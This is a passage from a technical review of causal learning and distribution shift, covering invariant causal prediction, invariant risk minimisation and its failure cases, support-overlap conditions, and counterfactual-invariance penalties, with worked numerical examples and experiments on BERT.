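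In the example, a decision $D$ affects a bit $B$, which may affect a bit $A$. The agent's utility is 1 if $D=A$ and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know whether $B$ affects $A$. Setting $B$ to 0 stops the decision from influencing the environment. $A$ is then 0 with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know, and the agent chooses 0. The observer now applies this intervention with probability $q$ and otherwise sets $A$ to 1. The probability that $A=0$ becomes $0.7q$, so the agent changes its decision at $q=5/7$.

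From that value, the observer recovers $P(A=0\mid do(B=0))=1/(2\times5/7)=0.7$. Repeating the procedure with $B$ set to 1 gives 0.1. The two results differ, so $B$ is a cause of $A$.

Unlike in the original setting, the observer in this procedure must know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. For the sprinkler, this means knowing how watering and rain together determine whether the lawn is wet. The procedure can then recover the rest of the model, such as how the chance of rain depends on the month. It also assumes optimal policies, and the workshop paper describes an extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

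The running time of extraction grows exponentially with the number of variables. It includes the term $n^3b^{2n}$, for $n$ variables with up to $b$ values each. For 20 binary variables, this term is about $9\times10^{15}$.

The workshop paper also covers sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. The observer takes two consecutive time steps and treats the earlier decision as an ordinary random variable that follows a fixed policy. If the rules of the environment don't change over time, the relations within and between these two steps describe the whole process.

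If the rules do change, two steps may mislead. In the paper's example, an irrigation system raises soil moisture in the dry season but has almost no effect once rain has soaked the ground. An observer who studied two rainy days would wrongly conclude that irrigation never matters. Adding time to the state description or repeating the analysis for different periods could help, but each requires an agent that is optimal under more interventions.

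### When the causal graph is known

Transportability theory, which Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began to develop in 2011, starts from the causal graph and knowledge of which parts of the process differ between two settings. It determines whether the available data are enough to calculate a quantity in the new setting and, if so, gives a formula for it. In a technical report, Bareinboim (2025) describes the general form of such a method, which takes a question, a set of causal assumptions and some data, and returns whether the assumptions and data determine the answer.

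This kind of knowledge resolves the opening example. If we know that $X$ causes $Y$ and that only the frequency of $X$ has changed, then $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same as in training, and we should keep copying $X$. If we know that $Y$ causes $X$ and that only the frequency of $Y$ has changed, then $P(X\mid Y)$ is the same as in training. Let $r$ be the new frequency of $Y=1$. The unlabelled inputs show that

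$$0.8r+0.2(1-r)=0.74,$$

so $r=0.9$. From this we can calculate that $Y=1$ in 69% of cases where $X=0$, which makes 1 the better guess for every input. In both cases, data that could not reveal the direction are enough to find the best rule once we know it.

Knowing the causal graph is not always enough to adapt to a shift. If $X$ causes $Y$ and the shift changes how $Y$ responds to $X$, unlabelled inputs from the new setting carry no information about the new response, and we cannot recover it from the training data. We would need some labels from the new setting or a further assumption about the change.

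An agent may also know the causal model without knowing which intervention has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how the agent can still plan a sequence of decisions by assigning probabilities to both the current state and the possible shifts, then updating them as it acts. For a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value remains a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities, the property that standard planning methods for partly observed environments rely on.

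The negative results of transportability theory do not by themselves prove that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt. They show that no formula can give the answer without certain causal assumptions. Richens and Everitt point out that concluding that a successful agent must have those assumptions requires another premise, that everything the agent assumes is a constraint on the causal graph. Neural networks have other biases, which depend on their architecture and training, and in many real tasks these might lead to a good enough policy without any knowledge of the graph. Ruling this out in advance would be what Richens and Everitt call "proof by assumption".

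The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prove that robust adaptation requires causal knowledge. It shows only that observational data are not enough to answer every question about interventions, and an agent needs answers to just some of them. It also doesn't apply to agents that learn partly by acting, since their data already include the results of interventions. Theorem 1 avoids both problems by starting from the agent's decisions, without restricting the data or biases that led to them. But it assumes those decisions are optimal under every mixture of local interventions.

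## What several labelled environments can and cannot reveal

People who train a predictor on photographs or hospital records rarely know the causal graph, but they often know where each example came from. In the two-bit example, this was enough to tell the two worlds apart. A relation that changes between training environments is not stable, but one that stays the same may also be unstable, because the training environments may just happen to agree on it. Most theorems about labelled environments state when a learner can rule out this coincidence.

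### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). They assume that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e,$$

where the weights $\gamma^*$ are non-zero only for a set $S^*$ of inputs. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment, while the inputs' own distribution may change in any way. In a linear structural causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no intervention acts on $Y$ itself. Nobody has to know what the interventions were.

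ICP has two steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test at level $\alpha$ whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same weights and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Return the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

The chain $X_1\rightarrow Y\rightarrow X_2$ shows why step 2 is necessary. Let each variable equal its cause plus noise of variance 1. We compare two possible second environments, one with the variance of $X_1$ raised to 4 and the other with the variance of the noise in $X_2$ raised to 4.

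| Inputs in the regression | Variance of $X_1$ rises | Noise in $X_2$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails: variance of $Y$ is 2, then 5 | Passes |
| $X_1$ | Passes | Passes |
| $X_2$ | Fails: weight is 0.67, then 0.83 | Fails: weight is 0.67, then 0.33 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Passes: both weights stay at 0.5 | Fails: weight on $X_2$ is 0.5, then 0.2 |
| ICP returns | $X_1$ | Nothing |

In the middle column, the regression on both inputs passes even though it uses $X_2$, an effect of the label, and it would fail if the equation for $X_2$ changed. ICP removes $X_2$ by intersecting the sets of inputs that pass. In the right column, the distribution of $Y$ never changes, so the empty set passes and ICP selects no inputs.

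Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, ICP returns only members of $S^*$. One of the subsets tested is $S^*$, which is wrongly rejected with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ is accepted, the intersection of all accepted subsets, which ICP returns, lies inside it. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested. With a single environment, the empty set satisfies the assumption trivially, so ICP identifies no causal predictors. With unlimited data, adding an environment can enlarge the set that ICP returns but cannot shrink it.

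Because of this caution, ICP often identifies few direct causes. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, it rejected most inputs as direct causes, including real ones. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added input, and for an image the inputs are pixels, which are not plausible causes of anything. ICP also requires the noise in $Y$ to stay the same across environments. In the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, changing $\sigma^2$ from 10 to 20 also doubles the noise in $Y$, so ICP rejects every subset, including the correct one.

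### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM is meant to avoid these problems. Instead of choosing among given inputs, it learns a representation $\Phi(X)$ together with a classifier $w$ that acts on it. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total risk over the training environments, $\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)$, among all pairs that satisfy

$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)\ \le\ R^e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

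The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible on top of $\Phi$ in all training environments. For squared error, this means the average label given $\Phi(X)=h$ is the same in every environment where $h$ occurs. Only the averages must match, so the noise in $Y$ may vary between environments.

Meeting the constraint means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment, which makes the whole problem hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. An obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, behaves badly. Suppose that $\Phi$ keeps $X_1$ and multiplies $X_2$ by $c$, and that $w$ ignores the second component. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, $\Phi$ approaches the right representation, but the penalty grows without limit because the best weight on $cX_2$ grows to offset the shrinking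 $c$.

The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is a better measure, since it varies smoothly and, for a convex loss and linear $w$, vanishes exactly when $w$ is optimal. One loophole remains: making $\Phi$ smaller and $w$ larger leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ becomes the whole predictor. The result is the practical method, IRMv1:

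$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Bigl[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ERM. For squared error, the penalty vanishes when $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi-Y)\Phi]=0$ in every environment, so multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce their error in any environment. In the three-variable model, the predictor that uses only $X_1$ satisfies this condition. The least-squares predictor fitted to both inputs at $\sigma^2=10$ does not, because multiplying its output by 1.022 would reduce its error at $\sigma^2=20$.

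### What the penalty lets through

Checking a single multiplier per environment is a much weaker test than the original constraint. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show the difference in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using an example where the label and two bits each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. The stable bit $X_1$ matches the label 90% of the time. The spurious bit $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

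| Predictor | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised version depends on $X_2$ even more than ERM does. A short calculation shows why. By symmetry, it is enough to consider predictors that output $a$ when both bits are $+1$ and $b$ when only $X_1$ is, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. If $X_2$ differs from the label with probability $\beta$, the penalty vanishes when

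$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies this equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. There are four solutions. Two of them, $a=b=0$ and $a=b=0.8$, ignore $X_2$, as expected. The other two have $a+b=1.25$, and IRMv1 picks the one with $a\approx0.956$ and $b\approx0.294$ because it has the lowest training error. In the two training environments, the right values of $a$ are 0.946 and 0.929, and the right values of $b$ are 0.385 and 0.5. The chosen $a$ is therefore too high and the chosen $b$ too low in both environments, but these errors cancel in the average that defines the penalty.

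Adding more environments doesn't help here, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct environments from this family already determine which predictors satisfy the exact constraint and which satisfy the penalised one. The problem is therefore the penalty. The practical harm is limited, though, since all three predictors in the table make the same yes-or-no predictions and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these matching rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM.

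Exact invariance also breaks down under sampling noise. Suppose $X_1$ matches the label with probability 75% in each of three environments, but the observed rates are 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. With small errors in the rates for $X_2$ as well, the only predictor that still meets the penalised constraint exactly is the one that always outputs zero. In practice $\lambda$ must therefore stay finite, and Kamath and colleagues note that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

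Even the exact version of IRM can select a predictor with a higher worst-case error when several predictors are invariant, because an invariant relation to the label doesn't imply an invariant error. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with a parameter $\theta$ between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ and two invariant predictors. One has error 0.47 everywhere, and the other has error $0.47+0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor because its error is lower there, although its worst-case error over the full range of $\theta$ is higher.

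### Too few environments

The two-bit example has only one spurious bit, but real inputs may contain thousands of spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments a learner needs in that case. In its model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The stable features follow a normal distribution whose mean, $y\mu_c$, is the same in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features follow a normal distribution whose mean, $y\mu_e$, and variance, $\sigma_e^2$, depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all the features, has unlimited data, and knows which environment each example came from.

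A small example, which is not in the paper, shows how IRM can fail when there are too few environments. It has one stable feature with mean $y$ and two spurious features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. All three features have independent noise with variance 1, and the two labels are equally common.

| Environment | Mean of $z_1$ | Mean of $z_2$ | Mean of $z_1+z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
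| Training 2 | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| Test | $-2y$ | $-y$ | $-3y$ |

Taken separately, $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be recognized as spurious because the strength of each changes between the training environments. Their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both, so its relation to the label looks stable. The stable feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The best classifier that combines it with the sum gives 99.0% in both training environments and satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, so IRM's objective favors it, but its accuracy falls to 6.8% in the test environment.

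A third training environment, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ had means $y$ and $0$, would reveal that their sum's relation to the label changes, because the sum's mean would be $y$ instead of $3y$. No linear combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$ would then keep the same relation to the label in all three environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule for linear mixtures. With $E$ training environments:

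- If $E>d_e$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint, with a classifier other than zero, ignores the spurious features.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using $d_e+1-E$ spurious dimensions, and it has strictly lower error than the best predictor that uses only stable features.

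IRM minimises error among the predictors that meet its constraint, so in the latter case it will choose one that uses spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments are enough for a linear representation of rank $r$ on $d$ inputs, but they gave no lower bound on the number needed. Both conditions look hard to meet for photographs, since a dataset from five countries can easily contain more than five spurious features.

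Several variants of IRM instead penalise differences in error between environments, or require the label's distribution to match in more than its average. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to these variants. The small case shows why they don't help. The stable feature, the sum and the label have the same joint distribution in both training environments, so a penalty computed from those variables can't detect the problem.

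### Environments that differ in the wrong way

Adding an environment doesn't always help identify which predictors survive a shift. In the small case, a third environment with means $3y$ and $0$ would leave the sum at $3y$, and IRM would still use it. Similarly, ICP returned no predictors when the second environment changed only the noise in $X_2$.

Kamath and colleagues ask when invariance in the training environments carries over to a whole family of environments that depends on a parameter $\theta$. It need not carry over just because the distribution changes continuously with $\theta$. They construct a continuous family on $0<\theta<1$ in which even data from every environment with $\theta<\tfrac14$ would not reveal the right invariances, because the family changes direction at larger $\theta$. But invariance in almost any two environments does carry over if the sets of inputs and labels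 are finite and the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, so that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere.

This is consistent with the rule that $E$ must exceed $d_e$, because a finite set of inputs allows only finitely many essentially different representations, and two environments chosen at random are unlikely to agree by accident on any of them. Continuous features allow infinitely many linear combinations, and some combination always fits the few environments at hand. The version that Kamath and colleagues prove for infinite input sets requires a continuum of training environments.

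*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, July 2026) presents a theorem centred on the pattern of shifts. The researchers propose a score for separating causal from spurious features in an already trained model. They use one environment as the reference. In each of the others, they replace a feature's values with random draws from the reference environment and record the average change in the model's output. The score is the variance of these averages across environments, divided by their squared mean.

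They assume that the causal features have the same distribution everywhere, while environment $e$ shifts the mean of every spurious feature by $\beta_e$. For a linear model with non-zero weights, the score is zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones if the distances $|\beta_e-\beta_{\mathrm{ref}}|$ are not all equal. Unequal distances require at least three environments. Shifts of 0, 1 and $-1$, with the first as the reference, give every feature a score of zero. In their simulations, replacing $-1$ with $-0.4$ separated the causal features from the spurious ones perfectly.

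The proof shows that this condition is a limit of the score, not of the data. In a linear model, the feature's weight cancels out of the score, which then depends only on the feature's distribution in each environment and not on the labels. Under the paper's assumptions, one could compare each feature's mean in two environments and call the feature spurious if the mean differed. Because the weight cancels, the score also can't measure how much a model relies on a feature. The spurious features in this model carry no information about the outcome once the causal ones are known, so an ideal least-squares fit would give them zero weight, a case the theorem excludes.

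The experiments are also weaker than the summary suggests. Vlontzos and colleagues report that their score detects shifts that IRM misses, but they compare it with a one-feature version of the IRM penalty, not with a model trained by IRM. Even that version ranked a spurious feature above a causal one 87% of the time in the case where it was supposed to fail, a result they attribute to sampling noise. On bicycle-hire data, 75% of the seven features ranked as most causal were causal, but a random ranking would average 67%, because eight of the twelve features counted as causal. One of the eight was temperature, which differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments and so breaks the assumption that causal features don't shift.

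### Non-linear predictors that only look invariant

The rule that $E>d_e$ environments are enough depends on linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider features that an arbitrary invertible function has mixed, with a representation that can be any function at all. They construct a predictor that behaves in two ways:

- Near the centres of the training environments, it uses only the stable features.
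- Everywhere else, it copies the ERM predictor.

With many spurious features, almost all examples from an environment lie at about the same distance from its centre, so balls of moderate size around the centres contain nearly all the training data. When $\sigma_e^2=1$, the share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\bigl(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets their size. For $d_e=1000$ and $\epsilon=1.5$, $p$ is about $3\times10^{-14}$. No realistic dataset would include an input on which this predictor differs from the ideal one. The IRM penalty doesn't expose it either, because the penalty is proportional to at most $p^2$.

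When a test environment's centre is far from all the training centres, nearly all its inputs fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious relations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error exceeds 97.5% minus a small term for the test inputs that still fall inside a ball.

This result shows that a predictor with a near-zero penalty can still fail far from the training environments, but not that training a neural network would produce one. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting, since ERM would also do well if the training environments covered everywhere test inputs might fall. That conclusion seems too strong for cases like the coloured digits, where the test environment contains the same combinations of colour and shape as the training data, in different proportions. IRM did much better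 than ERM there.

### Why linear classification needs support overlap

Inputs outside the training range cause problems even when everything is linear. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study a setting where the label depends on which side of a flat boundary the stable features fall, but is flipped at random with a fixed probability $q<\tfrac12$. Once the stable features are known, the spurious ones add no information about the label. They argue that most human-labelled images are like this, because people label a cow by the animal and not by the grass.

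Their Theorem 2 concerns training data in which the stable features are bounded and leave a gap on either side of the true boundary. With any number of training environments, every deterministic algorithm then has an error above $q$ in some possible environment, although the true boundary has error $q$ in every possible environment.

The proof uses another pair of worlds. Let the stable features be $u$ and $v$. In training, $u$ lies between 1 and 2 for one class and between $-2$ and $-1$ for the other, while $v$ always lies between $-1$ and 1. The rules "$u>0$" and "$u+v/2>0$" agree on all such points, so either could have produced the labels. They disagree at $u=1$ and $v=-4$, so in an environment concentrated there, one of them is wrong on every example except those with randomly flipped labels.

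Linear regression avoids this problem because its labels are numbers. Enough of them determine the slope exactly, and the line then extends to any input. A class label shows only which side of the boundary an input falls on, so boundaries with different tilts can fit the same labels.

The guarantee returns if the stable features in new environments take only values that occurred in some training environment, a condition called support overlap. Their frequencies may still change. The disputed point $(1,-4)$ can then never come up. This settles the boundary for the stable features, but a predictor may still use spurious ones. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals a stable bit $x_1$, and a spurious bit $x_2$ matches it with a probability that varies between environments. The rule

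$$x_1+0.9\,x_2>0.95$$

is right for all four combinations of bits. It therefore has zero error in every training environment and satisfies the IRM constraint, even with infinitely many environments. If $x_2$ takes the value $-1$ in a new environment, the rule is wrong whenever $x_1=1$.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if the overlap covers combinations of stable and spurious features, so that every kind of test input has occurred in training. A rule with no avoidable errors on those inputs has none at test either, even if it uses spurious features. Environment labels are then unnecessary. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Invariant Policy Learning* that, for choosing actions, invariance across environments matters only if some relevant variables are unobserved. If the overlap covers only the stable features, ERM and IRM can both fail.

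For that case, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which selects the predictor whose output has the least entropy among those with low error. In the example with bits, a representation that keeps only $x_1$ has one bit of entropy, while one that keeps both has about 1.47 when the two bits match 90% of the time, so the bottleneck discards $x_2$. They prove that this works when each spurious feature is a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise. In a synthetic test with three environments, ERM had 42% error and IRM had 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to zero. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck had 2% error but IRM with the bottleneck had 43%, so the practical method doesn't always achieve what the theorem guarantees.

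Support overlap is sufficient but stronger than necessary. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) requires only that every linear classifier of the stable features that is optimal in training is also optimal in the new environments. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the point $u=5$, $v=0$ lies outside the training range, but any line that separates the two training classes puts it on the correct side. New cases may therefore be more extreme than the training cases, as long as the training data already determine how to classify points in that direction.

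This condition concerns only the stable features, which the learner still has to find. Deng and Jia show that the bottleneck can select spurious features instead. In their example, a spurious feature is always $-2$ in one training environment and always 2 in the other, and the stable feature equals the spurious one plus or minus 1. The label is the sign of the stable feature. In training, the sign of the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature has zero entropy within each environment because it is constant there. In a new environment, the spurious feature is always 1 and the stable feature is $-1$ or 3, so the predictor is wrong half the time, even though both values of the stable feature occurred in training.

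Their remedy requires new labels. The algorithm extracts a feature, builds two artificial inputs in which that feature is extremely high and extremely low, and asks a person to label both. If the labels are the same, the algorithm removes the feature as spurious and starts again. Given these labels and the weaker condition, Deng and Jia prove that the method finds an optimal predictor for the new environments under the three patterns of spurious correlation they consider (one pattern also requires a separability assumption). The method works even with a single training environment, because the artificial inputs vary the feature directly.

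## Why the right independence penalty depends on causal direction

Developers often check a finished predictor by changing one detail of an input, much as Deng and Jia's method does during training. For example, they might replace "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ask how to train a predictor that passes such stress tests when altered inputs are too hard to produce in large numbers. They assume that the analyst knows which attribute should not matter and has recorded it for every training example. Even then, the right training penalty depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

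### Counterfactual invariance

Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not matter, $X$ the input and $f$ the predictor. Write $X(z)$ for the input that would have arisen if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

Nobody can check this on observed data, because each example has only one value of $Z$. A dataset may contain a review of a Mexican restaurant, but not the review that the same person would have written if the restaurant had been Indian.

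Let $X^\perp$ be the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a part exists when $Z$ is discrete, and that the counterfactually invariant predictors are exactly the functions of $X^\perp$. There is no practical way to list everything in a text that belongs to $X^\perp$, so they look for statistical relations between $X^\perp$, $Z$ and the label $Y$ that the causal graph implies. Every invariant predictor must satisfy these relations too.

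In their anti-causal example, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and $Z$ is the film's genre. The rating and the genre both influence what the reviewer writes. In their causal example, a model predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment. The readers vote after reading the text.

In either case, $Z$ and $Y$ may be associated for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. One possible reason is confounding, where something else affects both. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and people who read book reviews may vote more generously. Another is selection, where $Y$ and $Z$ affect which examples enter the dataset. If a site keeps only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, the horror films in the dataset will have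 unusually high ratings.

### What an invariant predictor must satisfy

Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives a testable condition, or signature, for each of three structures. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".

| Causal structure | Signature |
|---|---|
| $Y$ causes $X$ | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |
| $X$ causes $Y$, with possible confounding but no selection | $f(X)\perp Z$ |
| $X$ causes $Y$, with possible selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |

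An association is purely spurious if the rest of the input adds no information about $Y$ once $X^\perp$ and $Z$ are known.

The proof traces the paths that connect $X^\perp$ to $Z$ in each graph. If $Y$ causes $X$, every open path runs through $Y$, so holding $Y$ fixed makes $X^\perp$ and $Z$ independent. For example, horror reviews may contain more praise than other reviews because the horror films in the dataset are better, but among films with the same rating, praise is equally common in every genre.

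If $X$ causes $Y$ and a confounder $U$ affects both $Y$ and $Z$, the path is $X^\perp\rightarrow Y\leftarrow U\rightarrow Z$. Because $Y$ is a common effect of $X^\perp$ and $U$, $X^\perp$ and $Z$ are independent but become dependent once $Y$ is held fixed. For example, among reviews that readers marked as helpful, a badly written one probably got its votes from generous readers, so it is also more likely to be upbeat.

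Under pure selection, $X^\perp$ affects $Y$, and $Y$ and $Z$ together determine which examples enter the data. This makes $X^\perp$ and $Z$ dependent within the dataset, but holding $Y$ fixed removes the dependence. The association between $Y$ and $Z$ must be purely spurious. Otherwise, $Z$ could also affect $Y$ through the text, and holding $Y$ fixed would make $Z$ and $X^\perp$ dependent again.

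The same conditions appear in fairness research, where $Z$ is an attribute such as sex or race. There, $f(X)\perp Z$ is called demographic parity and $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ is called equalised odds. The two are usually incompatible, and the theorem shows which one counterfactual fairness implies under each causal structure.

### From signature to penalty

To train with a signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. For a binary $Z$, the marginal penalty is

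$$\mathrm{MMD}\bigl(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\,P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\bigr).$$

The conditional penalty computes the same distance separately for examples with $Y=0$ and examples with $Y=1$, then adds the two distances. Each penalty is zero exactly when its independence condition holds.

A predictor can satisfy the signature without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose $Z$ and another bit $S$ are independent fair coin flips, and the predictor outputs 1 exactly when they differ. It outputs 1 half the time for either value of $Z$, so $f(X)\perp Z$, but changing $Z$ reverses every prediction. This is possible because the signature constrains only the distribution of predictions, not how each example's prediction responds to $Z$. The signature can also mislead if some values of $Z$ never occur in training, or if the graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and $X$. Veitch and colleagues regard the gap between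 the signature and invariance as a basic limit of observational data.

One way around the gap is to generate counterfactual images, as *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) does. It uses a generative model to alter an image as if someone had intervened on an effect, then penalises any resulting change in the predicted cause. This tests individual examples, but the generated images are only as good as the causal graph the method assumes.

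### What the wrong penalty does

Two small datasets, neither from the paper, show how much the choice of penalty matters. Both have a binary label and a two-bit input, and one of the input bits reveals $Z$.

- **Film ratings.** The rating causes a "praise" bit that matches it 75% of the time. The genre $Z$ matches the rating 85% of the time because of which films the site lists. Praise and genre are independent given the rating, so the numbers are those of the earlier two-bit example.
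- **Helpful votes.** A "detail" bit $S$ and the sentiment $Z$ are independent fair coin flips, and the probability that readers find the review helpful is $0.1+0.3S+0.5Z$. Sentiment has no effect of its own on the votes. It predicts them because product categories with upbeat reviewers also have generous readers.

The table gives the highest training accuracy that each condition allows, including rules that sometimes choose at random.

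| Condition | Film ratings | Helpful votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, copies genre | 75%, copies sentiment |
| $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ | 75%, copies praise | 66.7%, uses detail and sentiment |
| $f(X)\perp Z$ | 59.4%, uses praise and genre | 65%, copies detail |

For each dataset, the matching penalty leads to the rule that copies the stable bit. The marginal penalty requires the film predictor to output 1 equally often for both genres. Praise appears in 67.5% of reviews in one genre and 32.5% in the other, so a predictor that copied praise would violate this condition. The best permitted rule always outputs 1 for praise in the genre with less praise but, in one version, only 74% of the time in the genre with more. The penalty therefore removes useful information and makes the predictions depend on genre.

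With helpful votes, the conditional penalty leaves some of the spurious dependence in place. For a detailed review, the best permitted rule outputs 1 every time if the sentiment is positive and 83% of the time if it is negative. It is slightly more accurate in training than copying the detail bit. But if generous readers move to the categories with gloomy reviewers, so that the probability of a helpful vote becomes $0.6+0.3S-0.5Z$, the rule's accuracy falls to 58.3%, while copying the detail bit still gives 65%.

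### When invariance helps after a shift

A predictor can pass every stress test and still predict badly, so Veitch and colleagues relate invariance to accuracy in a separate theorem. They consider shifts that change only the distribution of the confounder or the selection rule, leaving the causal relations and label frequencies unchanged. For anti-causal data, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss then also has the lowest test loss among invariant predictors. This is because the best invariant predictor depends only on $P(Y\mid X^\perp)$, which Bayes' rule gives in terms of $P(X^\perp\mid Y)$ and $P(Y)$, and neither of these changes. For causal data, the theorem requires a purely spurious association and, if there is confounding, that the effects of $X^\perp$ and the confounder on $Y$ are additive, as they are in the helpful-votes example.

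The result needs data from only one environment, because $Z$ varies within that environment. It also allows a predictor to rely on effects of the label, which Arjovsky and colleagues' definition rules out.

The fixed label frequencies matter. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that under label shift, the IRM constraint may stop a text classifier from adjusting to the different $P(Y\mid X)$ in each environment. A feature can therefore fail IRM's test even if the label affects it the same way in every environment.

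Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict. Suppose the input is a single bit that equals 1 only if $Y$ and $Z$ are both 1. Changing $Z$ can change this bit, so every invariant predictor is constant. But in every environment, the label is 1 whenever the bit is 1, and an invariant predictor cannot use this information. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and no value of $Z$ completely determines the label.

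### Experiments with reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a language model from Google. In one experiment, they gave each of 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery a random bit $Z$. They marked its value by adding "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to the words "and" and "the", then selected reviews so that $Z$ matched the label (a high or low star rating) only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual for every review. These data are anti-causal, since people write a review to explain their rating. Swapping changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy.

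A less artificial experiment used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, $Z$. The causal task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing". Veitch and colleagues again made $Z$ match the label in 30% of the training examples. As a stress test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, much as it does in the film example.

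They then varied the matching rate in the test data. Ordinarily trained models became much less accurate as the association reversed, and in the causal task they did worse than chance at a matching rate of 80%. Models with a small value of the penalty suited to the task's causal direction lost less accuracy, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. These results support the theory, although the causal data were partly artificial because the researchers created the association by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews.

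A third dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation such as "not", and $Z$ is whether one is present. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

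### Several attributes at once

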